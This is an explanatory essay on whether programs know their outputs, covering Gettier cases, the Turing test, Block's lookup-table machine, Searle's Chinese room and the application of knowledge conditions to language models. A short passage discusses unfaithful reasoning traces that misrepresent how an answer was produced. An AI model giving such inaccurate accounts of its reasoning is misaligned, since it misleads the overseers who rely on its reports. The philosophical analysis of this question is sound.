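# Whether a computer program can know what it outputs, and what reasoning traces show about it

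## The question and the terms it needs

A calculator, a chess program or a chatbot can give a right answer. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether right answers, even a long run of them, are enough to say that the program knows what it outputs, or whether it also matters how the program arrived at them. The dispute goes back at least to 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine's intelligence by its conversation. It has become more practical now that chatbots write out what looks like their working before they answer.

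### One number, three programs

A prime is a whole number above 1 that only 1 and the number itself divide evenly. Suppose three hypothetical programs are asked whether 221 is prime, and all three correctly print "no".

The lookup program holds a table that someone compiled earlier. One column lists the numbers up to 1,000, and the next labels each "prime" or "not prime". The program reads row 221 and prints the label.

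The Fermat program relies on a theorem that Pierre de Fermat stated in 1640. If p is prime and does not divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 on division by p. The program sets a = 2, puts 221 in the place of p, and works out the remainder of 2^220, which mathematicians write as 2^220 mod 221. The full number has 67 digits, but the program needs only remainders along the way, and a person can follow the same calculation by a short route:

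- 2^8 = 256, which leaves 35.
- 2^16 is the square of 2^8, and 35 × 35 = 1,225 leaves 120.
- 2^24 is 2^8 × 2^16, and 35 × 120 = 4,200 = 19 × 221 + 1, which leaves 1.
- 220 = 9 × 24 + 4, so 2^220 leaves the same remainder as 2^4, which is 16.

A prime would have left 1. So 221 is composite (not prime), and the program has established this without finding a single factor.

The division program divides 221 by small primes in turn, as a schoolchild would. A composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, and the square root of 221 is a little under 15, so the program only has to try 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. The remainders are 1, 2, 1, 4, 1 and 0, so 13 divides 221 exactly, and 221 = 13 × 17.

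Which of these programs knows that 221 is not prime, and which knows why? The division program seems closest to knowing why, since it has the two numbers whose product is 221. The Fermat program has the basis for a proof, though many people would hesitate to call "2^220 leaves 16" the reason 221 is not prime. The lookup program has only the entry. In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Socrates says that someone who knows, unlike someone with a merely correct opinion, has "an account of the reason why", which holds the opinion in place. Rebus Community's *The Analysis of Knowledge* takes the dialogue as the origin of the most influential definition of knowledge.

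### Knowing that and knowing how

Propositional knowledge is knowing that something is the case, such as knowing that 221 is not prime. Knowing *whether* 221 is prime is also propositional knowledge, because a person knows whether it is prime by knowing the proposition that answers the question.

Knowing how to do something seems different from knowing that a proposition is true. Cath (2019), in *Knowing How*, gives dancing the tango, riding a bike and solving a certain equation as examples of knowing how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes a swimming instructor who points at a swimmer and truly tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too". The beginner now knows a true proposition about how to swim but may still be unable to swim.

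The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in the 1940s that knowing how and knowing that are distinct kinds of knowledge, and most philosophers agreed for decades. Their opponents, the intellectualists, hold that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, which the knower grasps in a practical way. One of them, Carlotta Pavese, models this practical grasp on a computer program, a set of instructions that breaks a task into the smallest steps a system can carry out. So it would be fairly natural to grant that the division program "knows how" to test for primes, at least in the sense of having the ability. Whether it also knows *that* 221 is not prime is a further question, unless the intellectualists are right.

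### Justified true belief, and what went wrong with it

The traditional definition of propositional knowledge has three parts. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) discusses, someone knows a proposition exactly when all of these conditions hold:

1. The proposition is true.
2. The person believes it.
3. The person's belief in it is justified.

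The truth condition is met, since 221 is composite. The belief condition is harder to apply to a program. In an exchange with Sprevak and Louise Antony (Lipton and Sprevak 2006), Peter Lipton said that a machine with beliefs would have to form representations of how the world might be, and philosophers disagree about whether computers can. Rapaport (2014) offers a deliberately undemanding definition, which he himself describes as flawed. On this definition, a computer believes P when P is true and its database contains a representation of P, and the belief is justified when the computer deduced P from axioms it also stores. Some computers would then know things. The lookup program would have a belief about 221 but no justification for it, while the division program could know that 221 is composite if it deduced this from stored axioms of arithmetic and stored the result.

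The third condition, justification, is whatever makes a belief well founded rather than a lucky guess. A program that tossed a virtual coin would print "no" for 221 about half the time, but hardly anyone would say that it knew the answer.

*Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) shows that a belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. In one of its examples, Smith has applied for a job. The company's president has assured him that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he knows neither of these things. His belief is true and he has good grounds for it, but he doesn't know it, because his grounds concern Jones and the belief is true because of facts about Smith.

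The same thing can happen with a table of primes. Suppose the person who compiled it was careful everywhere else but misread 221 as 212, saw an even number and typed "not prime". Someone who looks up 221 then forms a belief from a source they had good reason to trust, but the belief is true only by accident. Almost all epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, accept that such cases refute the traditional definition. They have proposed many repairs, but none is widely accepted.

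A second disagreement, about what justification is, matters more for programs. On one account, justification consists of reasons or evidence in the believer's own mind. The believer need not be able to argue for the belief; most people know that five plus five is ten but would struggle to defend it. On the other account, justification depends on reliability, and the believer need not have any view about it. The simplest reliabilist theory of knowledge counts a true belief as knowledge when it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. Fred Dretske, who defended reliabilism, thought that appealing to reliability better accounted for knowledge in non-human animals, which cannot give reasons.

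Whether the three programs' answers are justified depends largely on which account of justification one takes. If justification means having reasons, the division program's work supplies a reason for its answer and the lookup program's does not. If it means reliability, a carefully checked table is as good as any other method. The Fermat program is harder to classify by reliability. The theorem guarantees that it is right whenever it prints "not prime", but it can be wrong when it prints "prime". For example, 2^340 leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 341, although 341 = 11 × 31. Such failures are rare (with a = 2 there are 21,853 of them below 25 billion). With a = 38, however, the program would have failed on 221 itself, since 38^220 leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 221. Whether its process counts as reliable therefore depends on how broadly one describes it.

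### Decision procedures and traces

A decision procedure is a method that, for every question of a given kind, halts with a correct yes or no. Trial division is a decision procedure for "is n prime?", given enough time and memory. The lookup program is not, because its table stops at 1,000. The Fermat program is not either, because it answers yes for 341, which is 11 × 31. The definition requires only correct answers, so a decision procedure can print yes or no without giving reasons.

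People who want more than the one word often ask for a trace, and they use that word for at least three different things.

An *execution trace* is the complete record of the steps a program took on one input. It is accurate by definition, though it may be enormous and may not help anyone understand the answer.

A *certificate* is extra output that lets anyone check an answer without trusting the program. If a program answers that 221 is not prime, the number 13 can serve as a certificate, because a single division confirms that 13 is a factor. The check works regardless of how the program found 13.

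A *reasoning trace*, also called a chain of thought, is the text a language model writes as its working before its final answer. It is usually far easier to read than an execution trace. But the model generates it as output, and the definition doesn't guarantee that it matches the model's internal computation.

| Program | Execution trace for 221 | Possible certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | One reading of row 221 | None from the table alone |
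| Fermat | Squarings and multiplications, with remainders, ending at 16 | The number 2, with which anyone can repeat the calculation |
| Division | Six divisions, with remainders 1, 2, 1, 4, 1, 0 | The factor 13 |

Faithfulness is the degree to which a reasoning trace describes the computation that produced the answer. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) likewise distinguishes whether a model can produce a plausible explanation from whether that explanation is connected to the structure of its behaviour. A reasoning trace can be correct but unfaithful. If a model wrote out six divisions for 221 after some other process had already determined the answer, the arithmetic could all be correct, but the trace would still misrepresent how the answer was produced.

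### What a language model is

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, using an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model predicts well what comes next. In use, the model splits the incoming text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Asked whether 221 is prime, it may output "No, 221 = 13 × 17". Nobody programmed in a table of primes or a division routine, and the output doesn't show whether the model's computation was closer to looking something up or to dividing. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the output is a string of tokens, which someone must map to a proposition before assessing its truth.

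A reasoning model is a language model that generates intermediate steps before it gives its final answer, which takes more computing time. Two accounts of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that governments initiated, describe the steps a little differently. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* describes such systems as breaking problems into smaller parts. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes them as generating several outcomes and comparing them before selecting one. Both connect the technique with better results in mathematics. The model produces the steps as text, token by token, and each new token can depend on all the text before it, so the steps can influence the answer, though experiments are needed to show how much they do.

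### Two views of what knowing requires

The answers-only view holds that whether a program knows something depends only on the answers it gives, or would give, to questions. Michael Dummett, a philosopher of language, came close to this view in 1976. He wrote that if a robot behaved in just the ways essential to a speaker of a language, one could credit it with implicit knowledge of the right theory of meaning as fairly as one credits a human being, "even though their internal mechanisms were entirely different". Some everyday talk also fits the view. A teacher asked how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria may simply count those who write "Vienna". Some epistemologists infer that "know" has a lightweight sense which requires only true belief, while others regard such talk as loose.

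On the process view, whether a program knows also depends on how it produces its answers internally. The standard statement of this view, by the philosopher Ned Block, is about intelligence rather than knowledge. He uses "psychologism" to mean the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing behind it. On this doctrine, as Block (1981) describes it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, two systems could be exactly alike in everything they do and would do, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not at all, because they process information differently. We already describe actions in a somewhat similar way. In an example of Block's that appears in MIT's *24.09x Minds and Machines* (2015), the same series of motions is throwing if it has one mental cause and a dance to shake off ants if it has another.

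The answers-only view can distinguish the three programs even though they agree about 221, because it also counts the answers they *would* give to other numbers. The lookup program has nothing to print for 1,009, and the Fermat program gets 341 wrong. The two views therefore conflict only over systems whose answers would match on every question. A stored table big enough to contain every answer would be one such system, and Block's argument against the answers-only view relies on a machine of that sort.

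The process view does not require a machine to work as people do. Block imagines Martians who behave as we do but have very different psychological mechanisms, and he says that denying them intelligence for that reason would be crude chauvinism. The view is also compatible with using answers as evidence. Antony, in the exchange with Lipton and Sprevak, recommends looking at a machine's overall behaviour and asking whether the best explanation is that its inner workings meet the conditions for understanding.

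Both views appear in writing about language models. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes the process view, which holds that a model's outputs may be coherent and often correct, but the mechanism that generates them is not a form of judgment. *The Polite Liar* (2025) denies that models have knowledge in the way humans do, but argues that this hardly matters for assessing them. It argues that the assessment should depend on whether the outputs function as claims to knowledge and whether the system has the evidence to back them.

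A reader can also learn something from a program that knows nothing, as one learns the temperature from a thermometer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend the claim in their title, *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, but allow that people can use those outputs to acquire true beliefs and even knowledge. So an answer's usefulness to a reader does not show whether the program knew it.

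### Could a yes/no procedure leave a record like human reasoning?

The other question is whether a procedure whose only job is to decide yes or no could produce a trace that looks like human reasoning. The division program nearly does so for 221. With a few words added between the numbers ("2 does not go into 221, 3 does not, ..."), its execution trace reads like a pupil's homework. The Fermat program's trace would look stranger, although a number theorist might recognise it. Somebody could also add a column to the lookup program's table that stores the pupil's working as text, and the program would print it without dividing anything.

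These records could be identical even if they were produced in different ways. A record might prove that the answer is right, as the working for 13 × 17 does no matter who writes it down. It might also show that the program went through the recorded steps, or that going through them amounts to the kind of reasoning people do. The last of these claims is the hardest to establish.

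## Thought experiments on right answers and inner process

Philosophers test the answers-only view and the process view on imagined machines, because no two real systems agree on every question anyone could ask them. Most of their examples concern thinking, intelligence or understanding, so applying them to knowledge takes an extra step.

### Judging a machine by its conversation

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, starts with the question whether machines can think. Answering it would require defining "machine" and "think". If he took the definitions from ordinary usage, the answer would depend on something like a Gallup poll, which he calls absurd, so he replaces the question with a test. In the version philosophers usually discuss, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person in one room and a machine in another. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell which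 is which after a fixed time, such as an hour.

In a passage that Block quotes, Turing considers the objection that a machine might think, but so differently from a person that it fails the imitation game. He notes that a man pretending to be a machine would fail too, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. Turing thinks the objection is strong, but not a concern if some machine does play the game well. He therefore treats a pass as good enough but draws no firm conclusion from a failure.

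The judge in Turing's test never looks inside either room, so the test is a practical form of the answers-only view. Turing offered it as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think, which he thought was badly posed. That is a weaker claim than a definition of thinking. Later writers turned the test into a definition, and the counterexamples below are aimed at that later version.

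### The beliefs of a thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that engineers need to speak of machines' beliefs. He considered it legitimate to ascribe a belief or a piece of knowledge to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. An engineer with the full text of a program could in principle predict its behavior by simulating it, but the simulation might run a billion times too slowly. It may be quicker to suppose that the system is refusing to run a user's job because it wrongly believes that the user's quota is exhausted.

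McCarthy's best-known example is a thermostat. It turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the chosen temperature, turns it off at a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. McCarthy ascribes three possible beliefs to it (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He does not ascribe beliefs to it about other subjects, such as who won the battle of Waterloo. Nor does it need to understand the concept "too cold", since those words belong to our language and not to the thermostat. He admits that nobody needs to talk about beliefs and goals to understand a thermostat, and that he chose the example partly to provoke.

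The vocabulary of belief and knowledge is more useful when something breaks. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house became too hot, he wondered whether one thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were cold or another mistakenly believed that the water was. Neither did; a controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water and "couldn't", because a valve was stuck. He would even say that a thermostat still *knows* whether the room is too cold after someone cuts its wires to the furnace, because saying so helps the repairer rule out the thermostat as the fault.

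McCarthy only partly supports the answers-only view. He prefers to define beliefs by the machine's internal states, because behaviour can hide a belief. For example, someone may think you are thick-headed but be too polite to say so. For McCarthy, a good assignment of beliefs to states should give the machine beliefs that are reasonably consistent, include obvious consequences of one another and change sensibly with new information. The beliefs should also make its actions look like reasonable ways of pursuing its goals. If two assignments explain the machine equally well, he takes the one with fewer beliefs, so he ascribes none to stones. This approach requires someone to consider the machine's states, which Turing's judge never does, but the machine need not store sentences or reason as people do.

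McCarthy remarks that the philosopher Daniel Dennett expressed very similar views in *Intentional Systems* (1971). Dennett calls this approach the intentional stance. Someone who takes this stance towards a chess program ignores its code, assumes that it wants to win and knows the rules and the position, and predicts the move a sensible player with those beliefs would make. On this view, a system has the beliefs that best predict its behaviour. McCarthy thought that Dennett credited chess programs with too much. He said that the programs of the time had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general.

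The same consideration applies to the three programs from the previous section. If we say that the lookup program believes that 221 is not prime, we can predict that it will print "not prime" for 221, but we can predict the same thing by saying that row 221 contains those words. Ascribing the belief lets us predict more about a program that also leaves 221 out when it lists primes, uses its factors 13 and 17 to simplify a fraction, and corrects a user who calls 221 prime. McCarthy and Dennett thus have a reason to treat some systems that give right answers as better candidates for knowledge than others, and they can give this reason without describing what happens inside the systems.

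### A machine that stores every conversation

Block set out to show that no amount of right behaviour is enough for intelligence. He first repaired the opposing view so that he would not be arguing against a weak version of it.

The human judge was one weakness. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it replied with one of its stock questions about fathers. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. If a machine were intelligent whenever it fooled a judge, its intelligence would depend on how gullible the judge was. Block therefore drops the judge and assumes, for the sake of argument, that someone could define a "sensible" reply without circularity. Some people could answer sensibly but don't, perhaps because they are paralysed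 or are pretending to be stupid, so the repaired version defines conversational intelligence as the *capacity* to produce a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks.

He then describes a machine that has this capacity:

1. Take every sequence of sentences that a person could type in an hour. English has finitely many words, so there are finitely many such sequences.
2. Keep only those that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. A large and clever team could in principle list them all. To make the replies convincing, the team might write them all in one character, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha.
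3. Store the list in a simple machine. When the interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
4. When the interrogator replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues like this until the hour is up.

The machine passes because the list covers whatever the interrogator types. If the interrogator asks whether 221 is prime, the machine might answer "No, dear, it's 13 times 17". Asked how it knows, it would print an explanation suited to Aunt Bertha, perhaps with the six divisions written out, but it would not have divided anything. The team thought of every reply beforehand, including each explanation of an earlier reply. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that the capacity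 for sensible replies is not sufficient for intelligence, and that psychologism, his version of the process view, is therefore true.

The argument rules out only this one way of producing conversation. He says the machine lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, and he admits that he cannot say much about what that richness is.

Claude Shannon and McCarthy (the McCarthy who later defended ascribing beliefs to thermostats) had pointed out in 1956 that a simple machine with an astronomically large table of conversations could pass Turing's test. Block rediscovered the idea, and philosophers now often call the machine Blockhead.

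### How large the table would be

Block estimates how many sequences of sentences are possible in an hour-long conversation. He starts from the psychologist George Miller's figure of about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words. He assumes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of these make sense, and that each conversation contains 100 of them. That gives (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible sequences. By comparison, a common estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is about 10^80.

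Block also describes a much smaller design, a branching tree that holds one reply to each thing the interrogator might say. Only the interrogator's 50 sentences multiply the possibilities, so on the same assumptions the tree needs about (10^15)^50 = 10^750 replies. The tree would still be impossible to build. Even a test of five exchanges would need about 10^75 replies, and a sixth exchange would raise the number to 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

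A table for a single exchange, by contrast, could fit in a large data centre, since 10^15 replies of roughly 100 bytes each would take up 100 petabytes. Passing a longer test is therefore stronger evidence against a stored table.

### Replies to Block

Block accepts that such a table may be physically impossible but denies that this matters. If someone defined "life" in a way that made paper clips alive, he says, we could reject the definition without having a better one. In the same way, anyone who *defines* intelligence as a capacity for sensible replies must accept what the definition implies, even about machines that nobody could build.

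A defender could give up the definition and instead propose a psychological law that any creature that can converse sensibly is intelligent. Block replies that the obstacle to the table is physical, a limit on how much information fits into a given space. If matter were infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit inside a head while human psychology stayed the same, and the supposed law would be false. This reply is weaker than the one about definitions, because a defender can say the law was meant to cover only creatures in a world with our physics, where a stored table can't support a long conversation.

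Another response is that the conversation does display intelligence, but the intelligence of the people who filled the table. Block agrees, but he then has to explain why the same isn't true of every machine that people design. He answers that if his machine makes a good pun, someone on the team thought of that pun for that exact conversation, and a colleague could praise that person for it. A machine that its designers had equipped to learn and solve problems would make puns that none of them had thought of. Block also describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. His games are brilliant, but once we know the method, we can learn nothing about his own ability from them.

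Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), accepts that Block's machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to the nature of its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. He compares the machine to a suitor who recites love poetry that another man whispers to him. If he is right, the example does not refute the answers-only view, as long as "answers" means what the machine itself says, not lines it only relays.

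A case in a footnote to Block's paper poses a problem for this response. Block imagines that the table came into being by a cosmic accident, so nobody wrote the replies and the machine isn't relaying anyone's words. He thinks the machine would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as simple. Ben-Yami could answer that an accidental string of letters isn't speech, but then the table's history would matter as well as its answers, and a judge can't learn that history from the conversation.

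Dennett raised a different objection in response to an early version of Block's paper at a conference in 1978. The AI researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written that the task of intelligence is to avert exponential explosion, in which each further step of a task multiplies the resources needed. Dennett therefore proposed that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly, provided the system achieves it without such an explosion. This definition excludes the table, which grows by a factor of 10^15 with every exchange.

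Block answers that Dennett has conceded the main point, because the new definition places a condition on what happens inside the system. The definition may also be too loose or too strict. If the system need only postpone the explosion until the test is over, some compact version of the table might qualify. If it must avoid the explosion altogether, human beings might not qualify, since our own methods may work only because our tasks are short. Block also imagines a machine that computes the path of every particle in your body and then types what you would type. Running it for a decade means solving the same equations repeatedly, which need not involve any explosion, yet Block doubts that the machine would be thinking. His judgment is less secure here, as he concedes by calling the machine only "arguably" unintelligent. Some readers will think that a complete simulation of a thinking person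 is a good candidate for a thinker.

Block is right that Dennett's amendment departs from the pure answers-only view, but the departure is very small. A judge who knows the limits of physics can infer from a long and varied conversation, without opening the machine, that no lookup table produced it. That inference may be enough for an actual test.

Block's argument is about intelligence, and extending it to knowledge requires a further premise. A reliabilist who denies that Block's machine knows that 221 is composite, however reliable its table is, would have to argue either that the machine has no beliefs or that this kind of reliability isn't enough for knowledge. Block's argument doesn't settle either point.

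### Searle's Chinese room

Searle's argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) applies to programs of every kind, but its immediate target was work by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale on programs that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The program can answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story never says so, because the program contains a representation of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers held that a program like this literally understands the story, and Searle disputes that claim.

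Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He is then given a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first, and a third, with rules for which symbols to hand back. He identifies the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the symbols he hands back answers. In time his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. They also give him stories and questions in English, and to them his answers in both languages look equally good.

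Searle understands the words when he answers in English, but he understands nothing when he answers in Chinese by following the program's rules, although he does everything a computer running the program would do. He concludes that the computer doesn't understand either, and that no program can produce understanding just by being run. He argues that the computer lacks intentionality, the feature of beliefs and desires that makes them *about* something. He writes that a computer asked for 2 plus 2 will type "4" with no idea that "4" means 4.

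Searle tried the Chinese room example on several AI researchers and collected their replies. According to the *systems reply*, the man is only one part of a larger system that includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responds by letting the man memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head. The man now contains the entire system and still understands no Chinese. Some defenders say that he would contain two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle replies that the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which symbols follow which. He thinks the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it produces the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute.

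Searle has good grounds to say that his opponents assume what they need to prove, but his own step from the man to the system is open to doubt. He argues that if the man doesn't understand, nothing within him can, because the system is part of him. But parts often have features that the whole lacks, and a man who had memorised billions of rules might carry out a process without seeing its overall character. To rule this out, Searle needs an independent account of what understanding requires. He sketches one in which understanding comes from the causal powers of brains, or of anything else with equivalent powers, and researchers would have to discover what those powers are.

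According to the *robot reply*, a computer that received pictures from a camera and controlled arms and legs could connect "hamburger" with hamburgers. Searle observes that anyone who says this has conceded that manipulating symbols isn't enough by itself. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the limbs, but he doesn't know this and goes on matching shapes. He concludes that the robot has no understanding. Defenders of the systems reply can raise the same doubt here, because the robot as a whole might know what is in front of it even though the man inside doesn't know about the camera.

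Searle also objects to McCarthy's thermostat. He asserts, expressly without argument, that humans have beliefs while thermostats and adding machines don't, and that the study of mind starts from facts like this. If a thermostat had beliefs as literally as we do, he says, minds would be everywhere and AI could not explain what is special about minds. That conclusion is too strong, because McCarthy's conditions exclude stones and he finds it hard to ascribe beliefs even to cars. But the two men do disagree about the purpose of ascribing mental states to machines. McCarthy asks whether the ascription conveys information. Searle thinks "the adding machine knows how to add" conveys information as a metaphor does, and leaves open whether the machine knows anything.

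### Accepting one argument without the other

People often mention Block and Searle together because both describe a system with perfect answers and no mind, but their reasons differ. Block objects to how his machine produces its replies, and a machine with a better method might satisfy him. Searle writes that it is "not the point at all" that machines with the same outputs can work on different principles. He thinks no formal principles are enough for understanding, because a person could follow any of them and still not understand.

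Searle's argument applies equally to all three prime-testing programs. In his view, the division program shuffles symbols that mean nothing to it, just as the lookup program does, and finding the factor 13 brings it no closer to knowing anything about numbers. Block's argument does allow a distinction between retrieving an answer and working one out. But it doesn't show that six divisions are rich enough to count as thought, and Block might well say they are not.

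Block accepts his own argument but rejects Searle's. He expects that people could make a machine intelligent by giving it general ways of learning and solving problems, and that its intelligence would then be its own. He also thinks that some systems in which a person shuffles symbols by rule would be intelligent, if their states were causally related in the same way as ours.

Someone could also take the reverse position, agreeing with Searle that no program understands what its symbols mean but calling anything that can respond sensibly "intelligent". Block's table would then be intelligent but understand nothing. Before saying that a program knows something, one might therefore require both that its outputs mean something to it and that it reach them in a suitable way. An experiment that traced how a program found the factor 13 would bear on the second requirement but would not answer Searle's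 objection.

### What imagined machines can establish

A single imagined case can refute a claim of logical sufficiency, provided that we judge the case correctly. Block's table is a fairly strong case because its workings are simple enough to survey completely. We judge that it doesn't think because we can see that it searches a list and copies the next line.

Intuitions about other cases depend more on how the cases are described. Block had argued that a robot would lack a mind if an army of people did the work of its brain. The philosopher William Lycan replied that someone shrunk to the size of a molecule and placed inside a human brain would see only particles bouncing about, and might find it just as absurd that they amounted to experience. Block admitted that this changed the intuition, and warned against relying on such intuitions without asking where they come from. The warning applies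 to the Chinese room, whose story draws attention to a man confused by what he is doing and away from the enormous body of rules he is following.

Even a sound counterexample does not reduce the value of answers as evidence. Searle grants that if a robot's behaviour were indistinguishable from ours over a large range, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to suppose that it had a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. Block agrees that we normally judge intelligence by what a system can do, and adds only that such evidence can mislead. How often it misleads depends on the machines that actually exist. Some of them do print answers they have not computed, but we cannot learn how many from an imagined table of 10^750 replies.

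Answers can be good evidence of process when storage and time are limited. A table could hold the right label for every number up to 1,000, so a perfect score there is almost no evidence of method. But there are 9 × 10^99 numbers with 100 digits, far too many for any table. Only about one in 230 of them is prime, so a program that always printed "not prime" would be right more than 99% of the time, and a fair test would have to include plenty of known primes. A program that did well on such a test within a few seconds could not be looking up its answers. It also could not be dividing by small primes in turn, because it would have to try every prime up to about 10^50 to confirm a single 100-digit prime. The Fermat program would probably pass, though, so a judge who saw only the answers could not tell it from a program whose method never fails.

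## Definitions of knowledge applied to language models

Philosophers have begun to apply the traditional conditions for knowledge (truth, belief and justification) to language models. All three need some interpretation to fit a model, because philosophers devised them for people, who usually give one answer to a question and usually believe it.

### Which output counts as the model's claim

The statement that 221 is not prime is true regardless of who or what produces it. But a language model computes a probability for each possible continuation, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a model, asked in one word whether 221 is prime or composite, gives "composite" a probability of 70% and "prime" 30%. How often it is right depends on how its operators set it to select an answer, even though the network stays the same. If it always chooses the more probable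 word, it will be right every time. If it draws a word at random according to the probabilities, it will be right about 70% of the time. If it draws nine answers this way and keeps the majority, it will be right about 90% of the time.

One could treat the most probable answer as the model's claim, though that answer may change with the wording of the question. One could also treat every printed answer as a separate claim, as we do with a person who contradicts himself. Taking a majority vote over repeated answers does not solve the problem, because it only amplifies the answer that was already more probable. If the model had given "composite", the correct answer, a probability of 40%, a vote of nine would have been right only about 27% of the time. Anyone who says that a model's claim is true therefore needs to say how they obtained it.

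Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, argue that language models fail all three conditions, including truth. They take a proposition to be true if it corresponds to the facts, and they object that a model's outputs have no grounding in reality and that its training rewards good prediction, not truth. This objection seems misplaced, because the truth condition concerns the proposition, and 221 is composite no matter how the model was trained. A lack of grounding might mean that the model's words don't express a proposition, which is a problem about meaning, or that the model is right only by luck, which is a problem about justification.

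### Whether the output says anything

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that the outputs of current chatbots are literally meaningless, because chatbots seem to fail the conditions set by three widely held kinds of theory about what gives words their meaning. On externalist theories, a word refers to something through a chain of causes or social relations, and on some versions each speaker joins the chain by intending to use the word as earlier speakers did. On intention-based theories, the speaker must intend to communicate something. On convention-based theories, speakers must be following a convention, which requires that they could have done otherwise, so driving on the left counts as a convention and a heartbeat doesn't.

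People nevertheless learn things from chatbots, and Mallory explains this with the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. Someone who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot invites the hearer to imagine Italy as a boot, and the hearer learns where the town is. Similarly, a user who asks the voice assistant Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso imagines that someone has answered "Ouagadougou", and learns the capital. The user need not be deluded, and even Weizenbaum's secretary, who wanted privacy with a program that imitated a psychiatrist, may have been engaged in make-believe, like a theatregoer who cries when a character dies.

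The make-believe account explains how a reader can gain knowledge from a system that has none. But people can also play make-believe with a Ouija board, so make-believe alone doesn't explain why Siri is a better source. Siri is better because its answers reliably match the questions, as a pocket calculator's do. The account also doesn't rule out beliefs inside the model. Mallory treats what a network's text means and whether its internal states represent anything as separate questions, and remarks that a parrot's brain may represent things even if its speech means nothing.

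Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, defend the attribution of meaning to AI systems. Their main example is an invented program, SmartCredit, which gives a mortgage applicant a credit score of 550. The applicant asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. Showing her the neural network doesn't help, because with other training data the same network could have learned to estimate political affiliation. Cappelen and Dever look to the system's history, in which programmers adjusted the network over millions of old cases until its scores approached those of human assessors. They think existing externalist theories are modelled too closely on human beings, and try to remove the merely human features so that a system with no childhood or human language-learning can still mean something.

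SmartCredit's history leaves some doubt about what its output means. The number 550 could describe Lucie's creditworthiness or the score that a human assessor would have given her. If the assessors were unfair to people like Lucie, the output might be false on the first reading and true on the second. Likewise, a language model's "221 is not prime" might be about the number or about what people tend to write. This problem can probably be overcome, since a child also learns the word "prime" from a teacher's corrections and ends up talking about numbers, not about the teacher.

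If this theory works, a model's outputs can be true or false, but the model may still not believe them. Cappelen and Dever say in the same book that AI systems arguably lack beliefs.

### Three accounts of belief

The least demanding account treats belief as a disposition to answer. Krzanowski and Lipińska report one such definition, by Nora Kassner and colleagues, in which a model believes a proposition if it consistently affirms the proposition, its paraphrases and its implications. A model that believes 221 is composite should also say that 221 has a divisor other than 1 and itself, and should leave 221 out of a list of primes. A judge could check all this from the model's answers, without examining its internal workings.

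On a second account, knowledge requires an internal state that guides behaviour. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four criteria for a model's internal representation of truth: it should be accurate, be logically coherent, work the same way across subjects, and help to produce the outputs. The last criterion excludes information that is present in the model but plays no part in its outputs. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that being able to decode information from a model does not show that the model uses it.

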